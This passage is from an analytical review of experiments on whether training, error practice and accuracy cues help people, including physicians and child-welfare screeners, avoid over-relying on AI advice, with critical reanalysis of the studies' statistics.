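The form of the advice also limits the comparison. In the Deusto experiments, every sample appeared beside an explicit recommendation, so warned participants knew to compare the two. But when software misses a cancer, the radiologist has no recommendation to check. Skitka's briefings had no measurable effect on whether people noticed events that the system had not announced, and none of the experiments with texts, warnings or disclaimers tested whether people would find a problem that the AI had not mentioned.

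Researchers can also exclude people who ignore the training material. Puppart and Aru removed five pupils who had spent less than 30 seconds on the full text, roughly a fifth of those who received it. They did not apply this rule to the short text, so their final groups may have differed in diligence as well as in what they had read. An employer assessing a course has to include the staff who click through it, because they will still use the tool.

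These experiments also covered a shorter period than regular use of AI at work. The pupils in France took their test two days after the workshop, while the Estonian pupils and the Deusto participants began their tasks right after reading. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a disclaimer they see on every answer, but their participants saw it only four times.

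## Experiments in which people practise on the AI's errors

Researchers have had people practise on an AI's errors using logic questions, hotel reviews and reports of suspected child abuse. The experiments date from 2020 to 2024. The AI in them gave a single answer or prediction, so the results apply more directly to diagnostic software than to chatbots.

### What each step can teach

A full round of error practice has five steps:

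1. The trainee judges a case without the AI and records her answer.
2. She sees the AI's advice.
3. She gives a final answer.
4. The trainer tells her the correct answer.
5. She compares it with the AI's advice and her own two answers, and works out the reason for any mistake.

Steps 1 to 3 are the two-step design that researchers use to measure reliance, and the feedback turns this test into training.

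Step 4 alone teaches the trainee how often the AI errs, which may only make her more or less sceptical of all its advice. Step 5 could help her tell right advice from wrong, because in that step she works out how the two differ.

Suppose breast-screening software is wrong on 20% of images of dense tissue and 1% of other images, and 40% of images show dense tissue. Overall, it is wrong on 8.6% of images. A radiologist who learns only this overall rate has no reason to look longer at one image than at another. If she learns that the software is wrong more often on dense tissue, she can give extra time to that 40% of images, which contains 93% of the errors.

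Step 1 matters because the lesson depends on what she would have decided alone.

| Her first answer | AI's advice | What she can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | She can catch this kind of error herself |
| Wrong | Right | The AI is better than she is at this kind of case |
| Wrong | Wrong | She needs another source for this kind of case |
| Right | Right | Little about when to disagree |

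If a trainee sees the AI's advice straight away, she may never find out whether she would have caught its mistake. She learns that the AI was wrong, which can lower her confidence in it without showing her when to rely on herself.

Trainees can also learn the wrong lesson from a handful of cases. Suppose the AI errs on two of four practice cases, and the trainee can think of ten features that might explain the errors. One is the real cause, and each of the other nine appears in half of all cases at random. There is a 44% chance that at least one of the nine fits all four cases, appearing in both errors and in neither correct answer. With eight practice cases, half of them errors, the chance drops to 3.5%. Actual AI errors follow looser patterns, so real training would need more cases.

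The choice of cases matters too. In 2022, MIT News described a method that introduces people to an AI through examples of its strengths and weaknesses. Hussein Mozannar, one of the researchers, said people should see these "for themselves".

### A tutorial with four practice questions

In a 2023 study, He and colleagues tested a brief form of error practice with 249 people recruited online. Each participant answered 16 multiple-choice logic questions, first alone and then with advice from an AI. The first six and last six questions were tests, and the researchers set the AI to be right on four questions in each set. The four questions in between were practice, and the AI was wrong on two of them.

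About half of the participants saw the correct answer after each of four practice questions. If their final answer was wrong, they also read why the correct answer was better. The other participants answered the same questions without feedback.

On the last six questions, the tutorial had no significant effect on accuracy (p = .122) or on any measure of reliance. The smallest p-value was .031, for how often people corrected a wrong answer after receiving correct advice, but the researchers set a threshold of .0125 because they were testing four hypotheses. They planned the experiment to detect a moderate effect, roughly ten percentage points on a six-question test, so they could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

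He et al. suspected that the tutorial had helped some people and harmed others. After the first six questions, participants estimated how many they had answered correctly. The table shows how those who misjudged their score did before and after the tutorial.

| | Overrated themselves (50 people) | Underrated themselves (37 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 46% → 51% | 73% → 55% |
| Own wrong answers corrected after right advice | 24% → 36% | 68% → 45% |
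| Own right answers kept against wrong advice | 29% → 52% | 72% → 30% |
| Final answers that matched the AI | 60% → 57% | 68% → 70% |

The declines in accuracy and in both kinds of correct choice among people who had underrated themselves were statistically significant, but the gains among those who had overrated themselves did not reach the researchers' threshold. People who had underrated themselves followed the AI as often as before and kept far fewer of their own right answers. This does not fit He and colleagues' suggestion that seeing the AI fail made them overrate their own ability or lose faith in the AI, because either change should have led them to follow it less and keep more of their right answers.

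Luck is a simpler explanation for the pattern. Someone who happens to do well on six questions is likely to underestimate her score, and will probably do worse on the next six, an effect called regression to the mean. If everyone were equally good at these questions, luck would give scores over the 12 test questions a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. The actual figure was 16, so participants differed little in skill. After the tutorial, both groups scored close to the overall average of 57%.

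Data on the untrained participants could show whether luck caused these changes, because luck should have produced the same changes among them. However, He and colleagues provide that breakdown only for people who took the tutorial.

The same problem affects the finding that the tutorial improved self-knowledge. The average error in people's estimates of their own score fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14, but this average left out everyone whose first estimate was exactly right. Errors among people whose first estimate was wrong would probably have shrunk without training.

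He and colleagues also found that accuracy rose most among people whose overrating fell most (ρ = −0.77), and they conclude that better self-knowledge partly explains the better decisions. But they calculated overrating as a person's estimated score minus her actual score. If her actual score rises by two and her estimate stays the same, her overrating falls by two, so changes in accuracy and overrating would be correlated even if self-knowledge had no effect on decisions.

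Self-knowledge may still matter for how people use AI. In a controlled experiment, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (*The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, 2024) found that how much people benefited from AI depended jointly on their ability and on how well calibrated their beliefs were. Skill probably also limits what training can do. According to He and colleagues, Chiang and Yin's machine learning course reduced over-reliance among people who were good at the task, but did not change how the others relied on the AI.

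### Tutorials on fake reviews and debugging the AI

Another kind of tutorial uses an AI to make people better at the task itself. In 2020, Vivian Lai, Han Liu and Chenhao Tan developed tutorials on spotting fake hotel reviews, which taught people the patterns that an AI had learned from examples. This raises d, the term in the checking formula for the chance that a check catches an error. Employers could combine such tutorials with training that shows people the AI's mistakes.

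*To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) credits Lai and colleagues with showing that written guidelines for spotting fake reviews are highly useful. All of the study's 234 participants therefore received such guidelines, and the experiment tested whether "debugging" the AI would help further.

Participants first judged whether each of ten reviews was genuine or fake, once before seeing the AI's advice and once after. The advice was right for eight of the reviews. The AI also highlighted ten words in each review, using colour to show whether each word suggested a genuine or a fake review.

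Three groups, 177 people in all, then debugged the AI on eight more reviews, four of which came with wrong advice. They corrected any highlights that seemed mistaken and said whether they thought the advice was right. After each review, they learned whether the advice had been right and which highlights they should have changed. A control group of 57 judged the same eight reviews without feedback. Everyone then judged ten final reviews, and the AI was again right on eight of them.

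| Debugging groups | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 67% | 63% |
| Final answers that matched the AI | 68% | 66% |
| Own wrong answers corrected after right advice | 38% | 30% |
| Own right answers kept against wrong advice | 64% | 61% |
| Right advice accepted (calculated) | 72% | 68% |
| Wrong advice accepted (calculated) | 53% | 58% |

The last two rows follow from the accuracy equation, which applies here because every review was either genuine or fake. The resulting d′ is about 0.5 before debugging and 0.3 after. These estimates are rough because a small rounding error in the published averages can shift the acceptance rate for wrong advice by 2.5 points, but they don't suggest that people became better at telling right advice from wrong.

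The fall in accuracy was statistically significant, but debugging may not have caused it, because the change did not differ significantly between the groups, including the control group. The researchers randomised which set of ten reviews came first, so harder final reviews do not explain the fall. Participants may have been tired, since the session averaged 51 minutes instead of the planned 30.

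Debugging also did little to correct people's beliefs about the AI. Before and after, the three groups thought it had been right on about six of the ten reviews, when it had been right on eight. Following the AI every time would have given them 80% accuracy, so they had more to gain from accepting good advice than from rejecting bad advice. Showing them an AI that was wrong half the time was unlikely to make them accept more good advice.

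One of the groups started with the practice cases the AI handled worst and ended with those it handled best. When the AI's advice was right, members of this group corrected 29% of their own mistakes after the practice, compared with 43% before it. The researchers suspect that the bad first impression of the AI lasted, but the order of the practice cases made no significant difference overall.

A more basic limitation is that the AI's errors in the practice reviews had no pattern to discover. The researchers chose at random where the advice would be wrong, and they balanced the cases so that good highlights accompanied wrong advice as often as right advice. They also chose which questions the AI would get wrong in the 2023 tutorial. Participants could learn how often the AI failed and perhaps improve at the task, but they could learn little from step 5 about where to expect errors. The results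 are therefore evidence against brief practice on scattered errors, but much weaker evidence about practice with a real product that tends to fail on certain kinds of cases.

### Practice when nobody knows the right answer

In some jobs the trainer cannot supply step 4. For example, call screeners at child protection agencies in the United States decide whether to pursue referrals, which are reports that a child may be in danger. If a screener wrongly dismisses a referral, a child may suffer or even die. According to *Sibyl* (2021), agencies received 4.3 million referrals in 2018.

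Some child welfare agencies give screeners a risk score, which *Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores* (Eiermann and colleagues, 2026) describes as a forecast based on patterns in past administrative records. Screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have used one since 2016. *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022) reports, from interviews and observation, that staff there had little or no opportunity to learn about the tool or how to work with it.

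The screeners have information that the tool lacks. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) describes how they question the caller as well as look up the family's records. For example, a teacher might mention on the phone that a relative has moved in and now looks after the child, which would not yet be in any database.

*Training Towards Critical Use* (Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues, 2023) tests training in "critical use", the ability to weigh an AI's prediction against knowledge that the person has and the AI lacks. In a randomised online experiment, people got rapid, low-stakes practice in screening referrals with AI predictions. The novices came to disagree with the AI in patterns that resembled those of experienced workers. In their written explanations, participants drew on the case narratives, which the AI had not seen, to decide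 when to rely on it.

This result shows that practice can make people's decisions more like those of experienced staff, but not that it makes those decisions more accurate. Kawakami and colleagues chose a standard based on how people reach a decision because they doubt that accuracy against a recorded outcome is the right measure in such work.

The outcomes that agencies record are often poor measures of what really happened. Critics object that a model can predict whether an agency will remove a child from home without predicting whether anyone maltreats the child, according to *Predictive analytics in child welfare*, a page by the technology vendor CAI. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) calls such imperfect measures proxy labels and proposes a causal framework for them. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) links errors in measuring outcomes to harm in an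 agency's daily practice.

The screener's decision also affects what the agency later knows. If she closes a case and nobody calls again, the child may be safe, or abuse may be continuing unseen. If she passes it on and the family gets help, the child may stay at home, and the high score will look like a false alarm. A trainer who used these outcomes as correct answers would partly teach novices to repeat the agency's past decisions.

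Experienced workers' decisions avoid some of these problems, but a novice who overrides the AI as often as they do will not necessarily decide accurately. For a yes/no decision, more overrides improve accuracy only if more than half of the additional ones are right. Suppose a novice overrides ten of 100 recommendations before practice and 20 afterwards. If only three of the extra ten overrides are right, she makes four fewer correct decisions than before, even if she now overrides the AI as often as experienced workers do.

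*AI Knows Best?* shows that this can happen. Its online volunteers followed more of the wrong advice than its tutors did, but they were more accurate overall because they rejected less of the right advice. Call screeners may have better reasons to disagree with the AI, since they hear things that the AI isn't given. To find out whether their disagreements are justified, researchers would need a measure of maltreatment that does not depend on the agency's own response.

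Workers can help define what counts as good use of the tool. *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* describes a project in which workers helped design the training materials, including the learning objectives and measures of progress. Their involvement makes the training more likely to suit the job, but they could still be wrong about what good use is.

### Amount of practice and time before the test

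The 2023 tutorial and the debugging experiment were similar in design and had similarly discouraging results.

| | Tutorial (2023) | Debugging (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Practice cases | 4 | 8 |
| Wrong advice in practice | 2 of 4 (50%) | 4 of 8 (50%) |
| Wrong advice in the final test | 2 of 6 (33%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Feedback | Correct answer, with reasons if the participant was wrong | Whether the advice was right, and which highlights to change |
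| Time of the final test | Same session | Same session |

In both experiments, the AI erred more often in practice than in the test. This is reasonable because, at a realistic error rate, trainees would spend most of their time on correct advice. But trainees who assume the AI will keep erring as often as it did in practice may later reject good advice. Trainers could also tell them the true error rate, though neither experiment tested this.

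The final tests could measure reactions to wrong advice only roughly, since each participant saw just two pieces of it.

In the Berlin process-control studies, two missed alarms during practice helped students, but these students already knew how to find faults without the aid, and their instruments showed what was wrong. People judging logic questions or hotel reviews had no such instruments, and their training took minutes. Seeing two errors may remind skilled people to check the aid but may not teach others how to recognise a mistake.

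Neither the tutorial nor the debugging experiment measured whether people retained what they learned for days or weeks, or whether they could apply it to a different AI system. Retention matters because a radiologist, for example, might not see her software's next serious error until weeks after training.

Researchers could test whether the lesson lasts and what carries over to a different system by bringing trained and untrained people back after a month. Half of each group would use the original system, and half would use one that fails on different cases. If trained people rejected more of the original system's wrong advice than untrained people did, the lesson would have lasted. If they also rejected more of the unfamiliar system's right advice, they would have carried over mainly a general suspicion of AI advice.

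## Trials with physicians trained in AI

Physicians, unlike pupils and online volunteers, can check an AI's advice against years of medical training, but wrong advice still makes them much less accurate. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues tested radiologists who had no preparation for AI errors. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, those with moderate experience classified 81.3% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 24.8% when it was wrong. Their accuracy fell by 57 percentage points, compared with 60 for inexperienced radiologists and 37 for very experienced ones.

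In later trials, physicians diagnosed written cases, called vignettes, with the help of ChatGPT. In three of these trials, all by a team in Lahore, Pakistan, every physician had first taken a course on AI.

### Planted errors after a 20-hour course

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues at the Lahore University of Management Sciences ran the trial most relevant to short training, published in NEJM AI after a preprint titled *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Between June and August 2025, they tested 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course covering what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

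According to the registry entry reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the training had to include hands-on practice in prompting and evaluating content. The entry does not specify whether the course included practice with errors.

Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes, presented in random order. They could open a ChatGPT-4o recommendation for each case and use conventional resources. The researchers left the recommendations unmodified for 22 physicians and put deliberate errors into three of the six for the other 22. The errors were meant to be subtle and clinically important, but still recognisable to a trained doctor. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

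*Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025) describes a scoring plan in which physicians list three possible diagnoses for each case, with the findings for and against each, then name the most likely diagnosis and propose up to three next steps. Three physicians grade the answers without knowing which group each participant was in.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
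|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct top-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

The adjusted differences come from the team's statistical model and are somewhat larger than the raw differences of 11.6 and 14.4 points. In the preprint, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in reasoning scores was 8.3 to 19.7 points, so the harm is unlikely to be due to chance, though its size is uncertain.

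### How much harm each faulty case did

The scores in the table are averages over all six cases, but both groups received sound advice on three of them. If the wrong advice lowered scores only on the other three, the loss on those cases was twice the average, or 28 points on the reasoning score and about 37 points on the top-choice diagnosis. The unadjusted figures imply a smaller loss, with physicians choosing the correct top diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with wrong advice, compared with 90.5% in the group with error-free advice.

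Some physicians never opened ChatGPT's recommendations, so the errors could not have misled them. If 70% of the group opened the faulty recommendations and accounted for the group's entire loss, their average loss was about 40 points.

These estimates hold only if the planted errors did not affect how physicians handled the other three cases. A physician who caught an error might have distrusted ChatGPT for the rest of the session and rejected good advice, so some of the harm would have occurred in the cases without errors. She might also have become more careful and done better than she otherwise would have, which would hide part of the harm. Because the cases came in random order, the researchers could test for this by comparing physicians' answers on cases with sound recommendations before and after their first faulty one.

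Scores also varied much more in the group that received errors (a standard deviation of 30.5 points, compared with 19.7). One would expect this if physicians caught some errors and were badly misled by others. A small, uniform loss on every case would have left the spread about the same.

The average loss in a clinic would be far smaller than 14 points, because an AI would not normally be wrong on half of all cases. If ChatGPT gave seriously wrong advice on 5% of cases and each error lowered the score for that case by 28 points, the average loss would be 1.4 points, but the loss for those patients would be as large as in the trial.

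Newer models have replaced GPT-4o and may make fewer errors. The estimate of harm per faulty case depends less on the model, because the researchers planted the errors themselves. But a newer model's own mistakes could be harder to spot than planted ones.

### The missing untrained group

All 44 physicians had taken the course, so the trial measures how much wrong advice harms trained physicians, but not how much it would have harmed them without training. *Augmentation or erosion?* likewise notes that the course's failure to prevent the harm does not mean it had no effect.

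The published result, an average loss of 14 points among trained physicians, could mean that the course reduced the harm, had no effect on it or increased it, depending on how much untrained physicians would have lost. If they would have lost 21 points, the course cut the harm by a third, and a hospital might reasonably pay for it. If they would have lost 14, the course did nothing for this problem. If they would have lost only ten, it made matters worse, perhaps by making physicians more confident in a tool they had learned to use.

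Comparing the trained physicians with the untrained radiologists is not a fair test of the course, because their tasks differed. The radiologists read images with a suggestion always in view, while the physicians in Lahore read text and could ignore ChatGPT altogether. The comparison would also favor the course on only one of two measures. Even very experienced radiologists lost 37 points, while the physicians lost an estimated 28 points in reasoning and about 37 in top-choice diagnosis.

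The team could have run a better trial with the same course by randomly assigning half of the physicians to take the test before the course and half after it. Within each half, some physicians would again have received error-free advice and the others faulty advice, making four groups.

Such a trial would need to be larger. The preprint's confidence interval implies that four groups of 22 would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of training only if it changed the average loss by about 11.5 points. Detecting a reduction from 21 points to 14 would take roughly 240 physicians. That many specialists would be hard to recruit for an afternoon, though many hospitals would send more than that on a course.

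### Wrong advice from any source

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the effect in the Lahore trial resembles the effect of any inaccurate information. A physician given a false laboratory result will also diagnose less accurately, and nobody would attribute this to automation bias. On this view, the trial shows, unsurprisingly, that inaccurate information leads to worse decisions.

To find out whether the harm is specific to AI, researchers would need another control group that receives the same wrong recommendations from a source other than AI, such as a colleague's note. If physicians followed ChatGPT more often than the note, the difference would show how much the use of AI added to the harm.

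Some evidence supports the objection. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. Their diagnostic accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases.

The source of wrong advice arguably makes no difference to the patient. A hospital that introduces ChatGPT adds a new source of wrong advice and needs to know how often its physicians will accept it. The trial is good evidence of over-reliance, in the sense that physicians accepted wrong advice. It is weaker evidence of automation bias, because some of them may have searched thoroughly and still found the wrong recommendation convincing.

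If this objection is right and a plausible suggestion misleads physicians whether it comes from an AI or a person, lessons on how language models produce text may address the wrong cause. Practice in forming a diagnosis before reading anyone else's could help more, and it would also protect against a colleague's mistakes.

The trial also had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether physicians given partly wrong advice did worse than they would have done alone. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that did include such a group. Teng and colleagues randomly assigned 111 pre-clinical medical students to answer 25 multiple-choice questions without a language model, with reliable explanations from one, or with convincing but wrong explanations from one. The wrong explanations significantly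 lowered accuracy compared with no AI, and the reliable ones did not raise it.

The students who received misleading explanations also tended to be confident whether or not their answers were correct. Confidence would normally help a student decide when to ask a supervisor, so wrong advice may do harm both by changing the answer and by removing the doubt that might have led someone to correct it.

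### Two trials of access to a language model

Two other trials often make a more appealing argument for training. Both tested whether physicians diagnose better when they can use a language model, and neither included planted errors. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found almost no benefit. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, by the Lahore team, found a very large one. The physicians in the second trial had taken an AI course, while the first study provided none.

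| | Goh and colleagues | Lahore team |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | November–December 2023 | December 2024–May 2025 |
| Physicians | 50 in the United States | 58 in Pakistan |
| Model | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
| Time for up to six cases | 60 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Score with the model | 76% (median) | 71.4% (mean) |
| Score without the model | 74% (median) | 42.6% (mean) |
| Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) | 2 points (−4 to 8) | 27.5 points (22.8 to 32.2) |
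| Model working alone | 92% (median) | about 83% (calculated) |

The Lahore trial randomised access to ChatGPT, and physicians in both groups had taken the course. It therefore did not test the course, and it cannot show that training raised the gain from two points to 27.5. Its preprint nevertheless concludes that the results underscore the "critical need for AI education", and LUMS, the university, describes training in how to evaluate AI output as essential. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 simulation study, mentions recent work suggesting that language models help more when combined with AI literacy training.

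The scores are also evidence against this conclusion. Physicians with a language model scored about the same in both trials, with the untrained Americans slightly ahead. The large difference was among physicians without a model, who scored 74% in one trial and 42.6% in the other. A course on using ChatGPT is unlikely to have made physicians do badly without it.

#### Population

The two trials recruited different kinds of physicians. Goh and colleagues recruited through three American academic medical centres, and 44 of their 50 participants worked in internal medicine, the specialty closest to the test cases. About half were attending physicians, who have finished their specialist training. The Lahore trial was open to anyone with a basic medical degree and full or provisional registration in Pakistan, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The Impact of Large Language Models on Diagnostic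 Reasoning*. A less specialised group has more to gain from good advice on difficult internal medicine cases.

Other studies give mixed support to this explanation. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with a language model diagnosed more accurately than either students without one or the model alone. But the students in the experiment by Teng and colleagues gained nothing from correct explanations, so inexperience seems to leave room for improvement without guaranteeing it.

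#### Comparison resources

Both trials let the comparison group use any resource except a language model. Goh and colleagues give Google and UpToDate, a reference that physicians consult at work, as examples. The registry entry for the Lahore trial lists PubMed, a database of medical research, and Google without its AI summaries. A physician who regularly uses a reference organised by clinical question loses less without a chatbot than one who has to search research papers. Neither source shows how often participants opened each resource, so the size of this effect is unknown.

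#### Model and scoring

The Lahore physicians used a later model, but this probably does not explain their larger gain. GPT-4 scored 92% alone in the American trial, and GPT-4o scored about 83% in Lahore. Different cases and graders may account for the gap, so GPT-4 was not necessarily better, but its score suggests that the American physicians already had access to advice good enough to raise their own scores considerably.

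The preregistration in *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025) describes nearly the same points system that Goh and colleagues used, with credit for plausible diagnoses, supporting and opposing findings, a final diagnosis and next steps. But graders can apply the same system more or less strictly, and one trial reports medians while the other reports means.

#### The best case for training

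A stronger argument for the course is that physicians in Lahore apparently made better use of the model's advice than physicians in the American trial. In the American trial, the model alone scored 18 points higher than physicians working without it, and access to it raised physicians' scores by two points, or 11% of that gap. In Lahore, the gap was about 40 points, and access raised physicians' scores by 29 points, or 71% of it. Even a gain of eight points, the upper end of the American trial's confidence interval, would be only 44% of the American gap.

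Training could be the reason, but physicians who often don't know the answer may also be more willing to accept someone else's. A physician undecided between three plausible diagnoses will take a good suggestion that a more confident one might dismiss. Such uncertainty would lead physicians to accept more good advice even without training, but also more wrong advice.

Among the American physicians, those who had used a language model more than once a month gained five points from access to one, while less frequent users lost half a point. This is weak evidence about the effect of training, because the confidence intervals overlap heavily (−7 to 16 and −8 to 7) and people who choose to use a chatbot differ from people whose employer sends them on a course.

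The untrained Americans had something to learn. All 22 whose transcripts survived had used the model, so ignoring it can't explain why they didn't benefit. Goh and colleagues suggest that training in prompting might help, or that hospitals could build ready-made prompts into their systems. If poor prompts or unwarranted distrust kept physicians from benefiting, a course that warned them about AI errors would have addressed the wrong problem.

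The Lahore trials provide weak evidence in favour of ready-made advice. Physicians who received prepared, error-free recommendations in the trial with planted errors scored 84.9%, about the same as GPT-4o alone in the access trial. Physicians who had to question ChatGPT themselves scored 71.4%, despite their training in writing prompts. The cases and participants may have differed, so confirming this would require a direct comparison. Wrong advice prepared in advance would also reach every physician who opens it.

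According to LUMS, the physicians in Lahore outperformed the AI in 31% of cases, and Qazi attributes this to warning signs and contextual details that the AI missed. A course that taught physicians to look for such details could help them judge when to overrule the AI. To find out whether the existing course helped in this way, researchers would have to compare how trained and untrained physicians performed on these same cases.

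### Accuracy cues for trained physicians

The Lahore team's third trial tested a possible remedy for automation bias by randomising which physicians received behavioural nudges as they made their decisions. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six vignettes and optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors, this time for every physician.

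Physicians in the treatment group saw two cues when they opened a recommendation. The first was ChatGPT's overall accuracy on standard medical tests, meant to set realistic expectations. The second was a rating for the individual case, averaged across three language models from different families and shown as a number and a traffic light.

The light was red if the three models' average confidence was below ChatGPT's general accuracy, orange if it was at least that high but below 100%, and green at 100% (Syfrah, 2026, which reproduces the trial's registry entry). For example, suppose ChatGPT's general accuracy is 90% and the three models give a recommendation confidence scores of 95%, 80% and 60%. The average is about 78%, so the physician sees a red light.

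Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three cases with faulty advice, they scored about 15 points higher on those cases. They could also have gained on the cases with sound advice, since a green light would encourage them to accept it.

This result shows that physicians still made avoidable errors after the ten or more hours of training that the trial required. It does not show that cues work better than training, because all the physicians had been trained and none received the cues alone. One cue, a general accuracy figure, resembles the messages in the Deusto experiments. The other, a traffic light, points to particular cases, as Chiang and Yin's warning about unfamiliar data did. The traffic light seems more likely to improve discrimination, but the trial cannot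 separate its effect from that of the accuracy figure because physicians received both together.

The cues may work less well on errors that ChatGPT makes on its own. The researchers planted the errors in this trial, so three other models could easily give different answers. Language models trained on similar material may all repeat a real misconception, and the cue would then be green. A physician who has learned to trust the colours could then be worse off than one who saw no cue. Testing the system on ChatGPT's own mistakes would show how often the cue is wrongly green.

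The 7.6-point gain is also hard to compare with the 14-point loss in the earlier trial. The registry entry gives 18 points for the most accurate top diagnosis and one point for each plausible diagnosis, while the earlier plan gave only two points for the top diagnosis. Choosing the wrong diagnosis therefore loses a much larger share of the points in this trial. This trial enrolled 72 physicians, although the registry listed a target of 50. That would weaken the statistical result only if the team had decided to continue enrolling after looking at the data.

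### Medical students after a lecture

Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) studied much shorter training in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*. They gave 185 second-year medical students an introductory lecture on what AI can and cannot do. The students then ranked the possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again.

Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and stayed the same for 94. The students who started with the worst rankings improved most, as expected, since those with nearly perfect rankings had little room to improve. Some may also have improved just because they thought about the case twice. The study had no group that skipped the lecture and no group that ranked the diagnoses twice without a chatbot, so it does not show what the lecture or the chatbot contributed.

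The students also rated how much the AI had influenced them. Those who improved and those who got worse both gave higher ratings than those whose accuracy did not change. Hayden and colleagues conclude that the students did not seem to reliably tell helpful influence from harmful influence, and consider this consistent with automation bias.

The ratings do not quite support that conclusion, because students could correctly say that the chatbot had influenced them a great deal whether it had led them to the right diagnosis or away from it. To test whether students could tell the difference, the researchers would have had to ask them, before they learned the answer, whether the chatbot had helped or misled them.

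## Evidence from surveys, workplaces and accidents

None of the trials with physicians compared trained and untrained participants. Other researchers have compared people who already know more about AI with people who know less. Auditors have checked which staff took a course before using a tool, and accident investigators have examined what operators had learned. Much of this evidence comes from real work, but nobody assigned the training at random.

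### AI knowledge in a nine-country experiment

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave a military task to about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten more aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and some features hidden. In most rounds, they then saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

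The researchers also scored each person's AI background from 0 to 1, based on a short quiz, exposure to the subject, and experience with programming and AI tools. They estimate that people with the lowest scores changed their answer after 20% of AI recommendations, those with middle scores after 25%, and those with the highest scores after 16%. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this to a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overrate how much they know. If they are right, a brief AI course could do harm by moving beginners from the lowest scores to the middle ones, where people changed their answers most often.

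However, the 16% to 25% figures, like the switch fraction, combine corrected mistakes with new ones. People at the top of the scale may have resisted more bad advice, ignored more good advice, or disagreed with the AI less often. In a further analysis of people who had done poorly in practice, the share of relevant changes that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased, which suggests some improvement. That share leaves out everyone who kept their first answer, so it doesn't show how often people accepted right or wrong advice.

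The top of the curve is also based on few people. Three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31, and only 25 out of 9,016 answered both quiz questions correctly.

### Cadets and the general public

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

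| | Cadets (2025) | Public (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Average AI background score | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Women | 28% | 57% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched when the AI was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The estimates in the last row adjust for age, sex, practice accuracy, AI background and attitudes to AI. They probably understate the gap between cadets and the public, because only people whose first answer was right could make this mistake, and cadets were right more often. If each group was as accurate in the easier rounds as in practice, cadets gave up about 10% of their right answers when the AI contradicted them, and the public gave up about 35%.

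General knowledge of AI does not seem to explain this difference. In the adjusted model, people with a stronger AI background were no less likely to follow wrong advice. Skill at the task may explain more of it. The public scored 52% in practice, barely better than guessing, even with unlimited time. People who are guessing have little reason to keep their first answer. The model includes practice accuracy, but five rounds are too few to measure a person's skill well.

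The groups also differed in nationality, military instruction and the year they took part. Kahn and colleagues argue that the three-year gap matters little because recognising aircraft doesn't depend on knowledge of technology. They suggest that training helped the cadets but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Even if it did, the cadets' military education lasted much longer than an afternoon's workshop.

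The cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well tested the source of advice was. They changed their answer in 8.5% of rounds when the researchers described the AI or analyst as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they described it as still being tested. The public's rates were almost equal (11.7% and 11.4%). Relying more on a well-tested system is sensible at work, but it could not improve accuracy here because the advice was right equally often under both descriptions.

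Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that whatever protected the cadets from wrong advice did not make them more willing to follow correct advice. But the 45% probably counts as rejections some rounds in which people had already answered correctly, the AI agreed, and they kept their answer. The analysis covers 1,592 rounds, close to the 1,560 expected if it included every easier round with AI advice (702 people, five easier rounds each, and a four-in-nine chance of AI advice). The true rate of under-reliance could therefore be much lower in either group, and the two groups could differ.

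### AI literacy and overconfidence

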